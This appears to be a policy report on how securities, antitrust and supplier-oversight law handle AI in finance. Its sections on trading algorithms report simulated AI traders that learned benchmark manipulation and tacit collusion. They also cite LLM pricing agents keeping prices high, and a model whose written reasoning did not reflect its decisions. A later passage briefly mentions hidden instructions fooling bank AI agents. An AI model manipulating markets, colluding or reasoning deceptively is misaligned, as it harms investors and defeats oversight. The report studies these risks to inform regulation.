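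The SEC could settle many of these points under existing law by publishing its view of when personal recommendations from a general assistant count as advice. If a court disagreed, only Congress could close the gap. Registration would also bring obligations that may be hard for a general assistant to meet. Human brokers have to pass an exam on securities law, but an agent that can trade may not detect that a trade its user wants is illegal.

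## Trading algorithms and the law of market abuse

Some market abuse offences require proof of intent. When trading software follows written instructions, regulators can infer the author's intent from them. A program that learns its own strategy by trial and error may leave no such evidence. Several legal scholars, including Fletcher and Le, saw this as a weakness in the law, and experiments now suggest their concern was justified.

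### What US law requires someone to have intended

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, names two main elements of manipulation under US securities law: a manipulative act and "scienter", a guilty state of mind, which here means intent. Related laws have their own versions of the scienter element.

| Law | Conduct | What a case must prove beyond the conduct |
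|---|---|---|
| US securities law on price manipulation | Trades that create activity or move a price | The purpose of inducing others to trade |
| US securities law on fraud | A manipulative or deceptive device | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| US derivatives law on spoofing | Orders that the trader cancels before anyone accepts them | Intent to cancel when placing the order |
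| US antitrust law (Sherman Act, section 1) | Restraint of trade by two or more parties | An agreement |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Trades or orders that give false signals or secure an artificial price | Nothing, for the basic ban |

The first criminal conviction for spoofing shows how prosecutors prove intent when a machine places the orders. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia, whose programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. His programmer testified about designing the large orders so that nobody would fill them. If a program had learned the same pattern from an instruction to maximize profit, its programmer could not have given that testimony. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is also not enough to establish spoofing.

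Fraud laws narrow the liability gap. A fund that gets a surveillance alert about its program and leaves it running may be reckless, and most courts accept recklessness in place of intent in fraud cases. Part of the Securities Act of 1933 requires only negligence when the SEC brings the case, but that part covers only frauds on buyers. The gap is therefore widest for spoofing, and for the first time a program trades abusively.

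### A program that learned to move a benchmark

Rauterberg and colleagues tested whether a program would learn to manipulate a market without being told to. They built a simulated stock market and gave one trader a contract tied to a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price. This benchmark averages the prices of all trades over a period, giving larger trades more weight. Trillions of dollars in real contracts depend on benchmarks calculated from market trades.

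Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average price. It buys heavily during the day and loses $40,000 on those trades, but its buying raises the average by 10 cents. The fund receives an extra $100,000 under the contract and ends up $60,000 ahead. The researchers trained programs with two different learning techniques, telling them only to maximize profit, and both kinds found a strategy of this sort.

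The manipulator lost money to the other traders in the simulated market, so they gained overall and would have had no reason to report the manipulation. Outsiders whose contracts used the same benchmark lost money, and they might never have learned why the price moved.

The first element of the offence is also hard to prove here, because every trade was real. A fund that buys heavily because it wants the shares also raises the average price. Intent is the main difference between that fund and a manipulator, so a prosecutor who can't point to a motive has a very weak case. US courts already disagree about whether real trades can be manipulative solely because of the trader's motive.

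### How far EU law looks at effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, looks first at a trade's effect on the market. A firm may not make trades or place orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to secure an artificial price. The regulation lists algorithmic trading strategies among the ways to do this. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that regulators accept. If a trading program moved a benchmark by buying heavily, its owner would have to justify the buying, and it would not help much to show that the program had arrived at the strategy without instruction.

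Intent becomes relevant again when authorities want to punish someone. The EU directive on criminal penalties requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional. Germany imposes administrative fines for manipulation only if it was intentional or reckless. A regulator could still order the firm to stop, which may matter more with a program that would otherwise repeat the trade every day.

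The effects test makes trading harder for honest traders, since any large order moves the price. The EU requires the firm to justify its trades, while US law leaves the burden of proof with the regulator. Neither approach depends on whether a person or a program chose the trade, and Europe's technology-neutral rule closed much of this liability gap.

### Collusion without an agreement

In antitrust law, the missing element is instead agreement or coordination between firms. If the owners of two gas stations on the same street agree by phone to keep prices high, they break the Sherman Act. If each owner only watches the other's sign and neither cuts prices, US law generally allows it. EU competition law also prohibits "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements, but it still requires some form of contact or coordination, so firms may adapt to what their rivals do.

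Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether trading programs could reach the gas stations' result by themselves. In their simulated market, two speculators, such as hedge funds, know what an asset is worth before anyone else does. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random. A third group ignores the news and buys when the price is below its long-run average and sells when it is above. A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets a price. The asset then pays out what it is worth, and the next period begins with a new asset.

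A speculator who knows an asset is cheap wants to buy it, but buying raises the price. Suppose an asset usually worth $10 is worth $11 today, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by 20 cents. The prices are hypothetical, but the order sizes follow from the paper's formulas.

| What the two funds do | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete: each buys 167 shares | $10.67 | $55.56 each |
| Act as a cartel: each buys 125 | $10.50 | $62.50 each |
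| One cheats: it buys 188 and the other buys 125 | $10.63 | $70.31 for the cheat, $46.88 for the other |

Both funds do better if both hold back, but each can gain in the short run by cheating. Human cartels usually need to communicate to deal with this temptation.

The economists replaced the funds with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the previous period's price and asset value, and the current asset value. In the main version that comes to 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program revises one of them:

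new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

At first the programs mostly chose orders at random, but they gradually shifted to the orders with the highest estimates. They could not message each other and had no information about who else was trading.

The economists ran each experiment 1,000 times and scored the results on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many investors who ignored the news, the average score was about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because with two funds even a perfect cartel earns just 12.5% more than two competitors, as the table shows.

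The programs' profits came almost entirely from the investors who ignored the news. Each program earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and those investors lost about 108. More collusion also made trading more costly for others and prices less accurate.

### Punishment and bad luck

The programs reached these profits in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading, the last price showed whether someone had traded too aggressively. The economists disturbed the price to see how trained programs would react. The programs did not respond to a very small disturbance. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two periods, reducing their own profits, and then held back again, which is how a cartel punishes cheating. When the economists removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that the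 punishment sustained that profit.

In noisy markets, the programs profited from a mistake in how they learned. A large order loses a lot of money if random traders happen to push the price the same way. The program then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never corrects the estimate. After a lucky order, by contrast, the program keeps repeating the order until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Over time both programs come to trade too cautiously, which raises their profits. When the economists forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react, even though it lost money. The economists call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

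A regulator might try to prevent the punishment strategy by limiting how much trading programs can remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could make the learning mistake worse. More accurate prices, which regulators normally want, would reduce the mistake but also make cheating easier to detect and punish.

The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This fairly describes US antitrust law, but the requirement of an agreement is the gap that the economists are pointing out. The objection is stronger against the timid programs, which don't respond to each other at all. Even according to the Wharton paper, their behavior would not count as collusion under the definitions used in some earlier research.

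Europe's effects test would probably not help either. A fund that buys 125 shares instead of 167 is not sending a false signal in any ordinary sense, and no law requires it to trade aggressively on what it knows.

### Would real markets behave this way?

The programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one decision per second during US trading hours, the lower figure would take more than three years and the higher one about 8,500. The economists point out that firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulations. But a fund's programs would then learn against its own simulation of its rivals, and the restraint they learn might not last when they trade against the real ones.

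The simulated speculators also knew exactly what each asset was worth, which real traders almost never do. There were only two of them, and collusion generally weakened as the number rose toward nine. The result is therefore more worrying for specialized markets with a few sophisticated firms than for the shares of large companies.

In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues acknowledge that real trading systems may not rely exclusively on Q-learning. They also used the same algorithm with the same settings for all their programs, which they say helps collusion but is not necessary for it. *Algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 survey, noted that some findings of collusion by Q-learning programs did not hold up when researchers added noise. The results for the timid programs partly address that concern, since their profits rose with the noise.

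Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table, has produced similar results. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong (2024) used it to train competing market makers, and the gap between the market makers' buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level. The slow learning may also be a feature of Q-learning more than of AI in general. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work from 2026 in which a newer method reached prices above the competitive level after much shorter training.

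Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that programs can earn cartel-like profits without an agreement, but it is not evidence that any fund's programs are doing so now.

### Traders built on language models

Language models could change the legal question because they can communicate with each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played buyers and sellers of a metal. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger.

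Messages in which two programs discuss holding prices up would give a prosecutor a useful transcript. They are much closer to an agreement than anything two tables of numbers produce. A court would still have to decide whether software can agree to something on behalf of a firm whose managers knew nothing about it.

However, models can keep prices high without exchanging messages. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices. A firm could therefore unintentionally change how much its agent colludes by rewording a sentence in its instructions.

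The survey concludes that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. It reports a study in which the most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it made decisions. The model whose reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level. Written reasoning would also be an unreliable basis for proving what a program "intended".

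Most of these experiments concern sellers setting prices for goods. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a financial asset. Researchers gradually replaced random traders with language models from three families, and the more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. However, random traders are easy to improve on, and the experiment did not compare the models with competing professionals.

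The survey found few studies of agents trading together in a live market, and it notes that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding. Detecting collusion requires seeing the orders of several firms at once. US regulators can already do that for stocks and options through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, so they may be better placed to detect a pattern than to prosecute it.

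### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The case for reuse is much stronger for rules that require firms to control their trading systems, because those rules apply regardless of intent. In the best-known example, which did not involve AI, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012.

The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes a failure in the software that Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. When Knight updated the software, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function could no longer tell when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and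 never retested the function.

The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

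The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule. The rule, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one.

| What the rule requires | Where Knight fell short |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders above the firm's financial limits | The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders |
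| Controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| A documented system for managing the risks of market access | Nobody had to double-check new code, and staff had no instructions for an emergency |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews did not consider that the router might fail |
| A yearly certification by the chief executive | The certificate said that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply |

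The legal test is whether a firm's controls are "reasonably designed". The SEC found that Knight acted "willfully", but explained in a footnote that this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

None of this would have changed if the router had been a neural network. The SEC did not need to understand why the software sent each order, because it could show that Knight had no automatic way to stop it. The case is a good argument for technology neutrality, and it rests on a binding rule that the SEC enforced with a penalty.

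### When the program works as intended

Knight's program was obviously broken, and the firm's loss was nearly 40 times the penalty, so other brokers had good reason to improve their controls even if they thought the SEC would never notice them. If a program learns a profitable manipulation, its owner has no loss to warn them. The program's orders may be of normal size, well within the firm's limits and free of duplicates, so the controls that would have saved Knight might not block any of them.

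The market access rule also requires controls that ensure compliance with "all regulatory requirements", and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page refers to supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative trading patterns. These reviews help, but if manipulation requires intent, a broker could argue that a program without intent has broken no requirement. A separate FINRA rule from 2016 largely avoids this problem for spoofing because it describes a frequent pattern of trading without mentioning a state of mind. One such pattern is placing several orders on one side of the market, trading on the other and then cancelling the first group. The rule binds brokers, so a hedge fund that trades through one is covered only indirectly.

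The EU has had detailed controls on algorithmic trading since 2018, under its main law on investment firms. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and limit its first live trading. The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds, and an automated system must look for signs of manipulation. The firm must make sure that nobody can use its systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. That regulation defines manipulation by its effects, so the duty to prevent it does not depend on intent, whereas in the United States it can.

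European rules require a firm to test a trading algorithm again after a substantial update, but they don't specify when small changes add up to a substantial one. This leaves a gap for programs that learn as they trade, because they change a little every day.

US supervisors have started to address agents through guidance. FINRA's latest annual oversight report has a new section on generative AI. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report says that autonomous agents may require novel oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. A record of an agent's actions would help a broker find out how a manipulation happened. But every control described here applies to one firm at a time, so two programs at different firms could hold back together and still pass all of them.

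### Rauterberg's case for rules in advance

Rauterberg expects AI to push securities law away from punishing individuals and toward rules that shape the whole market in advance. Intent-based offences carry severe penalties and therefore require a lot of proof, and programs act too quickly and in too many places for regulators to handle case by case. He would have regulators rely more on lighter penalties that are easier to impose, and use exchanges and brokers to filter out disruptive trading. The aim would be a market that works well regardless of its participants' intent.

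Rauterberg's main example of new law is the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have made people who deploy AI liable for its violations of securities law without proof of intent, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent such violations. He notes that this amounts to a negligence standard. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

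Whether this means adapting existing rules or replacing them depends on the part of the argument. Stronger trading controls would be adaptation, because the market access rule already sets requirements in advance for a whole class of firms, and the SEC could use its existing powers to add a requirement to test learning programs for manipulation. Rauterberg himself notes that the SEC has long taken a system-wide view of how exchanges should operate.

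The liability clause in Warner's bill would replace the existing rule rather than reuse it. It would remove intent as an element of the offence, which only Congress can do where the statute itself requires intent. It would also apply only to AI, so a fund could be liable for a trade that its program chose but not for the same trade by a careless employee. A version covering all trades, human or automated, would be more technology-neutral and closer to the European approach, but it would also alarm large investors whose honest orders move prices.

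A negligence standard would not solve the collusion problem, because there would still be no violation to prevent. The nearest precedent predates AI. In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The Justice Department investigated and settled with the dealers. The SEC also adopted a rule requiring dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices, and the gaps narrowed sharply.

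The SEC made that change under its existing powers, and the new rule worked whether or not the dealers had an agreement. A regulator that found trading programs avoiding competition with each other could take the same approach. But the SEC knew in the 1990s that dealers were not showing better-priced orders. Nobody has yet identified an equally simple change that would make two programs that trade cautiously compete.

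## Dependence on the same AI models and providers

Market abuse controls check one trading firm at a time, and most financial supervision works the same way. This is a weakness when many firms rent AI from the same few companies. Examiners at two banks may each see a sensible contract with the same reliable supplier, but neither examination shows what would happen if that supplier failed both banks at the same time. This system-level gap can do harm in three ways.

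### Outages, similar decisions and shared weaknesses

The simplest danger is that a provider has an outage. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted online services around the world, including those of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain. An AI developer could have a similar outage. It could also release a worse version of its model, and its customers might take weeks to notice.

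Firms that use similar models may also make similar decisions, even when no system has failed. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about 1 reliable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at every lender, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so validation at any one of them would not reveal the difference. In markets, many funds using similar models may sell the same asset at once.

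The remaining danger is an attack on a weakness that many firms share. A fraudster whose hidden instructions fool one bank's AI agent can try them on every bank that runs the same model. AI can also help an attacker find a flaw in ordinary software that thousands of firms use, so even a bank that uses no AI is exposed.

These problems need different remedies, which can conflict. A second supplier helps during an outage, but it gives attackers another way in. It also may not make decisions more varied if its model was trained on much the same data.

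### Why ten small risks differ from one shared risk

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their AI service in a given year. In one case, each bank has its own supplier and the failures are independent. In the other, all ten use the same supplier.

| In a given year | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that lose service | 0.1 | 0.1 |
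| Chance that no bank does | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one does | 9.1% | 0% |
| Chance that two or more do | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

Each bank's own risk is 1% in both columns, and its examiner would see 1% in either case. With the shared supplier, more years pass without any trouble, but any trouble that does occur affects all ten banks.

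That matters if ten failures at once do more than ten times the damage of one. When one bank's payments stop, its customers can often use another bank, but not if every bank's payments have stopped. As a rough illustration, suppose one bank's failure does 1 unit of damage and the damage grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so ten failures together do 100 units. The average yearly damage is then 0.109 units with separate suppliers and 1 unit with a shared one, about nine times as much. To do no more damage on average than the separate suppliers, the shared supplier could fail in at most about 0.11% of years.

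A large AI company may well be more reliable than ten small ones, but nobody knows whether it is nine times more reliable. An individual bank has little reason to find out, because it benefits from choosing the best supplier while others bear most of the harm from a simultaneous failure.

### What the Cambridge survey found

The best recent evidence on how many firms share suppliers is a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed 628 organizations: 203 financial technology companies ("fintechs"), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators and central banks. They asked which developers' foundation models respondents used, and respondents could name several. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that firms adapt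 to particular tasks.

| Developer | Fintechs | Traditional institutions | All financial firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85% | 64% | 76% | 48% |
| Google | 64% | 47% | 57% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 42% | 24% | 35% | 12% |
| No foundation model | 2% | 9% | 5% | 24% |

The report's summary figures for OpenAI mix two groups of respondents. Its 69% share is among all respondents, including vendors and regulators, where it leads Google by 22 points. The 19-point lead that the report gives is among financial firms, where OpenAI's share is 76%. A contribution by economists at the Bank for International Settlements puts five developers' share of the models in use at over 80%, but the report's own counts suggest between 68% and 77%, depending on how one treats the answers grouped as "others".

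A more basic problem is that the survey doesn't distinguish using a model from depending on it. It counts a bank where staff polish emails with ChatGPT the same as a lender that could not process loans without it. The sample also isn't representative, because participation was voluntary and smaller institutions had a relatively large share, and the respondents assessed themselves. The survey is good evidence that many firms use models from the same few developers, but it doesn't show how much of the financial system would stop if one of those developers failed.

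The survey also asked about cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Among financial firms, 88% of Google Cloud's customers also used Google's models. The figures were 35% for Microsoft and 23% for Amazon, but they count only models those companies made themselves. Microsoft's cloud also sells access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon's sells access to Anthropic's. A bank could therefore have contracts with two AI developers and still lose access to both models if one cloud company fails.

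Only 21 of the 117 regulators that answered the question (18%) collect data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and another 45% have no plans to start within two years. Lack of training and lack of skilled staff were each cited by nearly half of regulators as obstacles to using AI themselves. Regulators named critical suppliers and outsourcing as a leading risk more often (43%) than financial firms (28%) or vendors (23%) did.

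### What a bank can demand from its supplier

The oldest tool is to make each firm responsible for its own suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, does this in unusual detail. A bank's contracts with technology suppliers must cover matters such as incident reporting, disaster recovery, inspection rights and subcontractors. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the supplier may also have to take part in tests that imitate a real attack.

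These duties reach AI developers only through their customers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a law firm's advice to suppliers, expects banks to question AI developers about their models' limitations, backup arrangements and dependence on cloud companies. It also advises suppliers to learn what the law requires of banks, so that they can resist demands that go beyond it. A large bank might win that negotiation, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

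A bank may not have a contract with the developer of an AI model it uses. If it buys a customer service program that runs on another company's language model, its contract is with the company that sold the program. The bank can ask who supplies the model and test how the product performs, but it has no direct right to inspect the developer.

Even perfect contracts would leave the shared risk in place. For example, ten banks might each name the same backup supplier in their emergency plans when it has room for only three of them. Each plan would look adequate by itself, but if the banks' shared main supplier failed, seven of them would have no service.

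DORA partly solves this by requiring each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. EU authorities combined these registers to find the suppliers that matter most, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. ("ICT" means information and communication technology.) A duty on individual firms therefore gave regulators information about the whole system. Any country could copy this part of DORA cheaply, and it would help even if regulators had no power over the suppliers.

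### Direct oversight in Europe

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities) oversee critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* lists cloud companies such as AWS, Google and Microsoft, along with data center operators, consultancies, software firms and the data company Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

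At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime.

The criteria for designating a supplier as critical are technology-neutral. They include how important the supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports essential activities and whether firms could replace it. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes a two-step test with 10% thresholds. OpenAI's 76% in the Cambridge survey would not be enough to decide whether it is critical, because the criteria concern use in functions that a firm cannot do without. As banks move AI from drafting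 emails to approving payments, a developer could become critical without gaining customers.

Designation lets the authorities demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier only for obstructing this work, and the supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can tell financial firms to stop using the supplier. They seem very unlikely to do so with a truly critical one, since the order would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent.

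The regime's reach outside Europe is also uncertain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some listed companies are EU subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same problem would arise with an American AI developer whose models and engineers are in California.

The UK's regime is similar but gives regulators stronger powers. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and the other financial regulators oversee them. The regulators can make and enforce binding rules for these suppliers, whereas the EU authorities can only make recommendations. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) adds that the suppliers must assess themselves every year.

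The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026 and covered companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. All four are cloud providers. In January, a parliamentary committee had called for the Treasury to designate both major AI and major cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The government says it may add more companies, and the law sets no limit on the number.

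In both places, regulators already have some influence over AI through the cloud companies. When a bank uses a model through Microsoft's or Google's cloud, regulators can ask how the cloud company keeps that service running. They cannot use the same powers to ask OpenAI or Anthropic how the model was trained or how a new version was tested.

### Examining a bank's suppliers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent list, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine and regulate certain services that other companies perform for a bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. Congress had check processing and bookkeeping in mind, but the law also covers "statistical, or similar functions", which could plausibly include using a language model to read loan files.

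An AI developer could argue that it sells a general tool and doesn't perform a banking function. The agencies do not appear to have tested this argument in public. Even if the agencies won, they would have authority over the service to the bank, not over the developer's decisions about what to train or release. The credit union regulator has no comparable power.

| Tool | Does it reach AI developers? | Designated so far | Main limit |
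|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' duties over suppliers | Indirectly, through contracts | Not applicable | No firm can see or manage the shared risk |
| EU oversight under DORA | It can, once they are designated | 19 companies, none of them a specialist AI developer | Authorities can only make recommendations |
| UK critical third parties | It can, once they are designated | Four cloud providers | Covers only services to the financial sector |
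| US Bank Service Company Act | Possibly, for some services to banks | No formal designation | Unclear whether general-purpose models count |

The perimeter gap is therefore narrower in Europe than it first appears. The EU and the UK can supervise an AI developer under existing law once they decide that it has become critical to finance.

### The response to AI hacking in 2026

In the spring, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Financial authorities, most publicly those in Europe, spent much of the rest of the year responding.

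The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It also issued a formal warning, which it published on July 7. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), the board judged that the newest models could find weaknesses, write working attacks and carry out entire attacks on their own, far faster and more accurately than earlier models.

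In a joint statement on July 31, 2026, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach*, the three European Supervisory Authorities warned that AI tools could target shared infrastructure and use single points of failure to reach many firms. But they called DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" and proposed no new law. They encouraged firms to list all their systems, scan them continuously instead of periodically, repair flaws faster and prepare for several systems failing at once. They said the annex of examples adds no requirements.

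The statement is a clear case of reusing existing rules with added guidance. The European Central Bank (ECB) had told the heads of large banks to fix, without delay, problems that its supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 test of cyber resilience. This supports the approach, because the existing rules had worked well enough to identify the weaknesses at those banks. The banks had not fixed them, so this part of the problem was one of enforcement.

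Installing every security update immediately makes a bank less exposed to attackers, but it also makes a supplier's mistake more likely to disrupt that bank and every other bank that does the same. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines. The authorities suggest that firms consider installing security updates automatically on high-risk systems, with testing and a way to reverse a bad update.

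American regulators have worked more quietly. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on unnamed sources. One of them, an executive at a large European bank, feared major damage to banking and markets within six months, though this is better evidence of the mood than of the risk.

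The Trump administration was also considering an independent body to vet the safety of leading AI models, modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). This would be a new institution outside financial law. It would vet models before attackers could use them, which financial regulators cannot do. Designating a developer as critical to banks would make its service more dependable, but attackers could still use another developer's models. CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent as well as Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

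By December, some in the industry wanted faster action. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on large technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws. A bank cannot fix its cloud provider's software, so it can only wait or switch off a service it needs. The case for direct oversight of suppliers is therefore stronger here than the case for more duties on banks.

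### Is concentration an old problem?

A common reply to these concerns is that finance has always depended on a few shared institutions. Most banks in a country use the same payment systems. After the 2008 crisis, governments pushed derivatives trades into a small number of clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, and then regulated those clearing houses strictly. The well-known remedies are to find out who depends on whom, arrange substitutes, rehearse failures and supervise whatever cannot be replaced. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, the ECB gave much the same advice about AI in November, recommending that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions.

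For outages, the reply is mostly right. The criteria for critical suppliers in DORA and the British law do not mention AI, but they fit AI developers well. However, both are recent statutes that gave financial regulators power over companies they could not previously oversee. Even a generous interpretation of the 2019 rules would not have let the Bank of England inspect AWS. Technology-neutral rules can therefore cover AI, but in these cases legislators had to pass them first.

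An AI model is also harder to replace than a payment network. If one payment network fails, another can deliver the same $100. A second language model may produce a different result from the same loan file, so the bank would have to validate it separately, retest its instructions and check its permissions before using it with customers. A bank that hasn't done this in advance doesn't have a usable backup. Keeping two models ready costs more, and some small banks will reasonably decide to go back to manual processing in an emergency, which works only if they still have staff who know how to do it. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight and of the ability to do the work by hand as a leading risk.

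The usual remedies for attacks are still the right ones, but they may be too slow. Checking for flaws every quarter was a tolerable risk for a bank when attackers needed months to exploit one. Existing law allows supervisors to expect more frequent checks, as requested in the July statement. Legal rules cannot settle whether firms and their suppliers can keep up in practice.

The reply is weakest on similar decisions, because a clearing house can fail but doesn't choose what its members buy. There is no agreed limit on how many lenders may use the same model. A limit would be hard to write, since two firms can get different results from the same model by giving it different data and instructions, and firms with different models may also behave alike. The danger is also unproven. In the simulated market described earlier, prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced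 random traders, so similar behavior may sometimes help.

Supervisors could start measuring the problem with powers they already have. They could give 20 lenders the same 1,000 invented loan applications and count the applicants whom all 20 refused, or give 20 funds the same alarming news and compare what their systems would sell. Each firm's result might look fine alone, but the overlap would show how much risk the firms share. Central banks already run stress tests in which many banks face the same imaginary recession, so this would be a modest extension. But of the 115 authorities that answered the Cambridge survey's question about AI-driven correlations in markets, only six collect any data on them, and 66 have no plans to begin within two years.

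## How reuse has worked in practice

Few authorities measure how firms' AI systems behave, so a lack of reported trouble is weak evidence that existing rules work. No bank is known to have collapsed because of an AI failure. The rules may be the reason, but banks may also have used AI cautiously, or problems may have gone undetected.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose the lender's agent described earlier has handled 5,000 loans without making a harmful payment. If it makes one such payment in every 10,000 loans on average, it still had a 61% chance of a clean record (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The lender would need about 30,000 loans without a harmful payment before it could be 95% confident that the true rate was no worse than one in 10,000. Even then, the record would be reliable only if someone noticed the harm, and a customer who pays a fee that a chatbot failed to mention may never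 complain.

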